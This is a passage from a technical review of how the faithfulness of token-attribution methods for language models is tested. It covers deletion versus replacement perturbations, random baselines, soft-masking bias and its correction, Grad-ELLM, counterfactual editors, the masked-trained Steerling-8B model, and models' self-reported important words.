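A single example is still weak evidence. If 4 of the 50 random sets do at least as well as the explanation, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or about 0.10. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 examples per dataset.

They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each test kept the top 20 percent of tokens. For attention scores, changing the operator moved the win rate across 55 percent, their threshold for positive evidence, in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task:

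| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is far larger than the median gap, which is about 3 points across all 28 combinations. Three of the five verdict changes come from shifts of 6 to 8 points near the threshold.

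But a large difference in one method's score between tests can reverse a ranking. On the same sentence pairs, the gradient's win rate for Llama 3.2 was almost the same under deletion (83.7 percent) and replacement (83.4 percent), yet attention beat it by 3 percentage points in one test and lost by 41 in the other.

Neither operator is always stricter. Deletion usually gave slightly higher win rates on short texts. On long reviews, replacement gave higher rates for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80 percent of a long review leaves very little normal text. But replacement can add new evidence, since a borrowed word like "dull" would support a negative label. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that indicate a label, but their filter blocked none for news topics. They estimate that such words are rare enough to have little effect.

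### Explanations that do worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had a win rate below 50 percent, 14 of them for gradients and 4 for attention. Nine of the 18 were between 45 and 50 percent. Several of these nine could be chance, since the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty print for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either side. Other results were clearly bad, such as GPT-2 on sentence pairs, where gradient scores beat random tokens only 29.5 percent of the time. In some short reviews, the gradient for Llama 3.1 gave its highest score to "a" and did not pick out the adjectives. The tokens it ranked highest beat none of the random sets, whichever operator the test used.

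Without a comparison to random sets, an explanation can look good because removing almost anything damages the output. Basu and Chakraborty show this with explanations that select steps of a model's reasoning instead of prompt tokens. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on film reviews, removing the chosen steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the explanation beat only 20 percent of random sets. They counted a comprehensiveness of 0.5 or more as a pass, a cut-off they chose themselves. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and comprehensiveness gave the more favourable verdict in 49 of them. ERASER reported random scores next to its results, but later papers often left them out, as in the tests of TDD on short sentences.

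Human judgement doesn't help to identify the bad explanations. On sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the chosen tokens overlapped with those people had marked, and found no detectable correlation between this overlap and the win rate in three models. With roughly 350 to 490 examples per test, they could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14, but they would have detected a strong one.

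The main tests, on prompt tokens, cover only two attribution methods and no model above 8 billion parameters. They also average attention over all layers and heads, a simple approach that methods like AT2 improve on. Other choices mattered at least as much as the operator usually did. Across five wordings of the prompt for short reviews, attention's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 43 to 73 percent. With the standard wording, the model classified only 52 percent of reviews correctly. On German texts, attention's win rate was 47 percent when the test kept the top tenth of tokens and 67 percent when it kept half.

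A lead of a few points under one operator, prompt and cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. Large win rates under both operators, such as attention's 95 and 96 percent for Qwen 2.5 on long reviews, are more convincing. Shilpika and colleagues also warn against comparing deletion results from tests with different perturbations.

### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Soft masking needs no cut-off. For sufficiency, the test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. For comprehensiveness, it removes the embedding with that probability. The test then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift, relative to the shift when every embedding is zero. Zhao and Shan used these measures to test ReAGent.

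Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can do better on such tests just by giving higher scores. Suppose two methods score the prompt "Joel complains about those", and method B's scores are the squares of method A's:

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| those | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| complains | 0.60 | 0.36 |
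| about | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Joel | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Average number of words kept** | 2.40 | 1.58 |

Methods A and B rank the words identically. If the model uses only "those", the sufficiency test keeps that word 90 percent of the time for A and 81 percent for B, and the comprehensiveness test removes it at the same rates, so A scores higher on both. A useless map that gave every word a score of 1 would get the full mark of 1 on each test, because the sufficiency test would remove nothing and the comprehensiveness test would remove everything.

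Real scores show the same bias, at least for sufficiency. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, well above integrated gradients at 0.089 and second among the eight methods. On comprehensiveness, random scores were in the middle of a closely packed group, so the bias is harder to see.

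The correction raises all of a method's scores for a prompt to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For a target of 0.395, method A's scores must be raised to a power of 2 and method B's to a power of 1, which makes the two sets of scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. This measure still depends on more than the ranking, since two methods with the same ranking get the same result only if one's scores are a power of the other's. The hit ratio has a similar weakness.

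### Grad-ELLM and the corrected rankings

Huang and Chan also propose a new attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. In each layer, it scores token $i$ by how much the token's part of the weighted sum in the attention step raises the logit of the next token:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ is the token's attention weight. If the vector is (3, 1), the gradient is (2, −1) and the weight is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 2.5. Grad-ELLM adds up these scores over several layers. For its weights, it rescales the raw attention scores to between 0 and 1 instead of using softmax weights, which are often close to zero for most tokens. The rescaling spreads the token scores over more of the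 prompt.

The table shows the corrected results, averaged over five datasets. Higher numbers are better. Value Zeroing sets a token's vectors to zero inside the network and measures the effect. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network.

| Method | Sufficiency: Llama | Sufficiency: Mistral | Comprehensiveness: Llama | Comprehensiveness: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
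| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Gradient norm | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

On sufficiency, every method beats random scores, but no method leads. Apart from ReAGent, all are within 0.02 of each other for each model.

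On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM comes first for both models, but its lead is fragile. For Llama, the lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where Grad-ELLM got 2.398 and random scores got 1.888. Values above 1 are possible because removing some words can shift the output further than removing all of them. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average falls to 0.55, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. For Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by 0.003, and random scores beat two of the gradient methods. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset by checking which did best on these same measures.

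Different methods came first in other tests in the same paper. When Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original prompt and changed only the embeddings, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh of nine on comprehensiveness for Llama. When they deleted tokens in order of their scores, Value Zeroing did best for Llama and attention did best for Mistral.

These results cast doubt on ReAGent's published lead, since Zhao and Shan measured it without the correction. But they don't show that ReAGent is a poor method, because Huang and Chan limited each run to 32 rounds of replacements to save time, while Zhao and Shan's runs averaged at least 110.

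### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

Deleting a token and zeroing its embedding both produce out-of-distribution inputs. If deleting "those" makes "drivers" less likely, the model may have relied on "those", or it may be reacting to a broken sentence.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the important words and avoid broken sentences. They trained it on texts with 5 to 50 percent of the tokens masked. Each training example contained the masked text, its correct label and then the complete text, so the editor learned to fill gaps to suit a given label.

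One test of an attribution method masks the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor fills the gaps to fit a different label. For example, a model might classify the phrase "clear sense of purpose" as positive. If the method scores "clear" highest, the editor might replace it with "no", which might change the label to negative. If the label doesn't change, the test masks 20 percent of the tokens, and so on up to 50. A method counts as more faithful if the label changes after fewer tokens are masked.

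The experiments used two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned on each task and one off-the-shelf chat model. To measure how natural the altered texts were, they counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. For the off-the-shelf model on short film reviews, 1 to 11 percent of the edited texts were out-of-distribution, depending on the editor and the attribution method, compared with 20 to 81 percent for deletion and over 93 percent for a special mask token.

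For the fine-tuned model, the figure was never above 2.3 percent, even with mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise strange text. The check itself may therefore have stopped working, so the low figure doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model copes well with damaged text.

The rankings of attribution methods also depended on the model. For the fine-tuned version, seven ways of replacing tokens gave similar rankings. For the off-the-shelf version, the three editors still agreed, but deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention gave quite different rankings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the editors' agreement as support for their method. But all three editors had the same kind of training on the same datasets, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

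The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked before the label changed, or 50 if it never did. Lower is better. The figures are averages over the three editors.

| Method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Off-the-shelf: short reviews | Off-the-shelf: long reviews | Off-the-shelf: news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
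| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Input times gradient | 41.0 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |

On the same reviews, the gradient norm beats random scores by 11.5 points when the model is fine-tuned but by only 3.4 when it is not. Without fine-tuning, the gradient norm does slightly worse than random on news topics. Rankings from fine-tuned classifiers, which make up much of the older literature, are therefore a poor guide to chat models. Integrated gradients may do badly here because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, far fewer than the method's inventors usually needed.

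Fluent replacements also change what the test measures. In "The film was long and I enjoyed it", an editor could turn a positive review negative by replacing "long" with "terrible", even if the model had ignored "long" in the original. A method can therefore score well by finding places where new words can change the answer, even if the model didn't rely on the original words there. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model. Their protocol covers only classification.

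### Training a model on masked text

The opposite approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs so that they are no longer unusual for it. F-Fidelity does this by fine-tuning an existing model on altered inputs before testing explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the one people use.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this objection by training on masked text from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask token replaces anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a block of text, and the model learns to restore them. A prompt with masked words therefore resembles the model's training data.

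They define an explanation as faithful relative to a set of interventions, such as masking single tokens, and a tolerance $\xi$. It has to meet two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict what each intervention does to the output:

$$|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in a logit and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the scores predict. The test is valid only if the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the interventions produce. Suppose the scores predict that masking "those" lowers the logit of "drivers" by 3, and the logit actually falls by 2.5. The explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 but not with one of 0.4.

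Under this definition, an explanation can be faithful for replacement and unfaithful for deletion. The definition requires researchers to name the intervention when they call a method faithful. It also excludes most published tests on ordinary language models, because those models were never trained on inputs with deleted or zeroed tokens.

Steerling's own input scores come from integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. Training includes the embeddings at both ends of the path, the mask and the real word, but never those in between. Madsen and colleagues argue otherwise, that the path passes through states familiar from training. Masking the token and measuring the change would avoid the intermediate points but would require one run per token.

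A mask also marks where a word is missing, so the model may infer the word from the rest of the prompt. Training on masked text therefore solves the problem of strange inputs but not that of redundant words, which also affects leave-one-out.

The paper's four interpretability metrics measure how well Steerling represents and uses human concepts, such as a topic or a tone, which it also learns from labelled text. None of them tests whether the input scores predict the effect of masking prompt tokens, so that needs separate evidence. Steerling's average benchmark results were within about 10 percent of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so training for interpretability need not make a model much worse. But this doesn't help someone explain an output from a model trained in the usual way.

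### Asking the model for its important words

Asking the model which words mattered is much simpler. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared these answers with attention and gradient scores on pairs of sentences and on short biographies of medical workers.

The models' own lists usually matched human choices better. On the biographies, the words Llama 3 8B listed matched the words people had marked with an F1 score of 59, where 100 is a perfect match. Input times gradient scored 39 and random words scored 22. This tests plausibility, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing could pass without any information about its own workings.

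Fayyaz and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the chosen words and counting how often the model changed its answer. On sentence pairs, this test failed for two of the models. Masking every word of both sentences changed Llama 2's answer in only 0.3 percent of cases and Mistral's in 2.3 percent. These models tended to give the same label whatever the sentences were, so no choice of words could have scored well.

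Fine-tuning the models on the task fixed this. The table shows how often masking then changed the answer on sentence pairs, with no more words masked than people had marked.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
| Named by the model (short prompt) | 40.3% | 55.0% | 50.7% |
| Attention | 48.0% | 61.0% | 48.7% |
| Plain gradient | 52.7% | 54.7% | 55.0% |
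| Input times gradient | 45.3% | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Marked by people | 49.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% |

The words the models chose beat random words, but the best attention or gradient method did better for every model, as did the words people had marked. Part of the gap may be because some models named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the test masked fewer tokens. On the biographies, the differences were small and the sample had only about a hundred texts.

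A more recent experiment shows why low rates in such tests need a reference point. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, for the single most important word in a tweet. Replacing that word with "[REDACTED]" changed the model's judgement of the tweet's sentiment in only 12 and 14 percent of cases. But when they tried every word in a sample of tweets and chose the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the answer, the judgement changed in only 34 and 30 percent. The models did badly, but their rates can realistically be compared only with about a third.

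Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the words found by this search. The rates on tweets rose to 30 and 26 percent, but the smaller model's rate on news topics fell from 25 to 20 percent. The search and the test both replaced words with "[REDACTED]", so some of the gain might disappear with another way of masking words. The gain was not limited to this replacement, however, because the trained models also got better at rewriting a sentence to change their own answer.

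*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether adding a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question would change the answer. Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own behaviour better than other models learned to predict Qwen3-8B's, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Self-explanations look better when the test is whether they help predict a model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers with and without its written explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These were full explanations rather than lists of words, so the result doesn't contradict the masking tests. A model could describe its general behavior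 correctly and still be wrong about which word in a particular prompt it relied on.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that masking tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. A model may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed, refuse to answer a damaged prompt, or change its answer because of a missing comma. These problems are good reasons to repeat each test and include controls, but they apply equally to saliency maps, so they don't justify exempting self-explanations from masking tests.

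Self-reported words can serve as suggestions for a more reliable method to check. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Their self-explanations took little computation but were relatively unfaithful, while separate attribution methods were substantially more reliable but took much more computation. Using the self-explanations to guide the attribution methods' search preserved the quality of those methods' explanations and reduced the time and tokens they needed.
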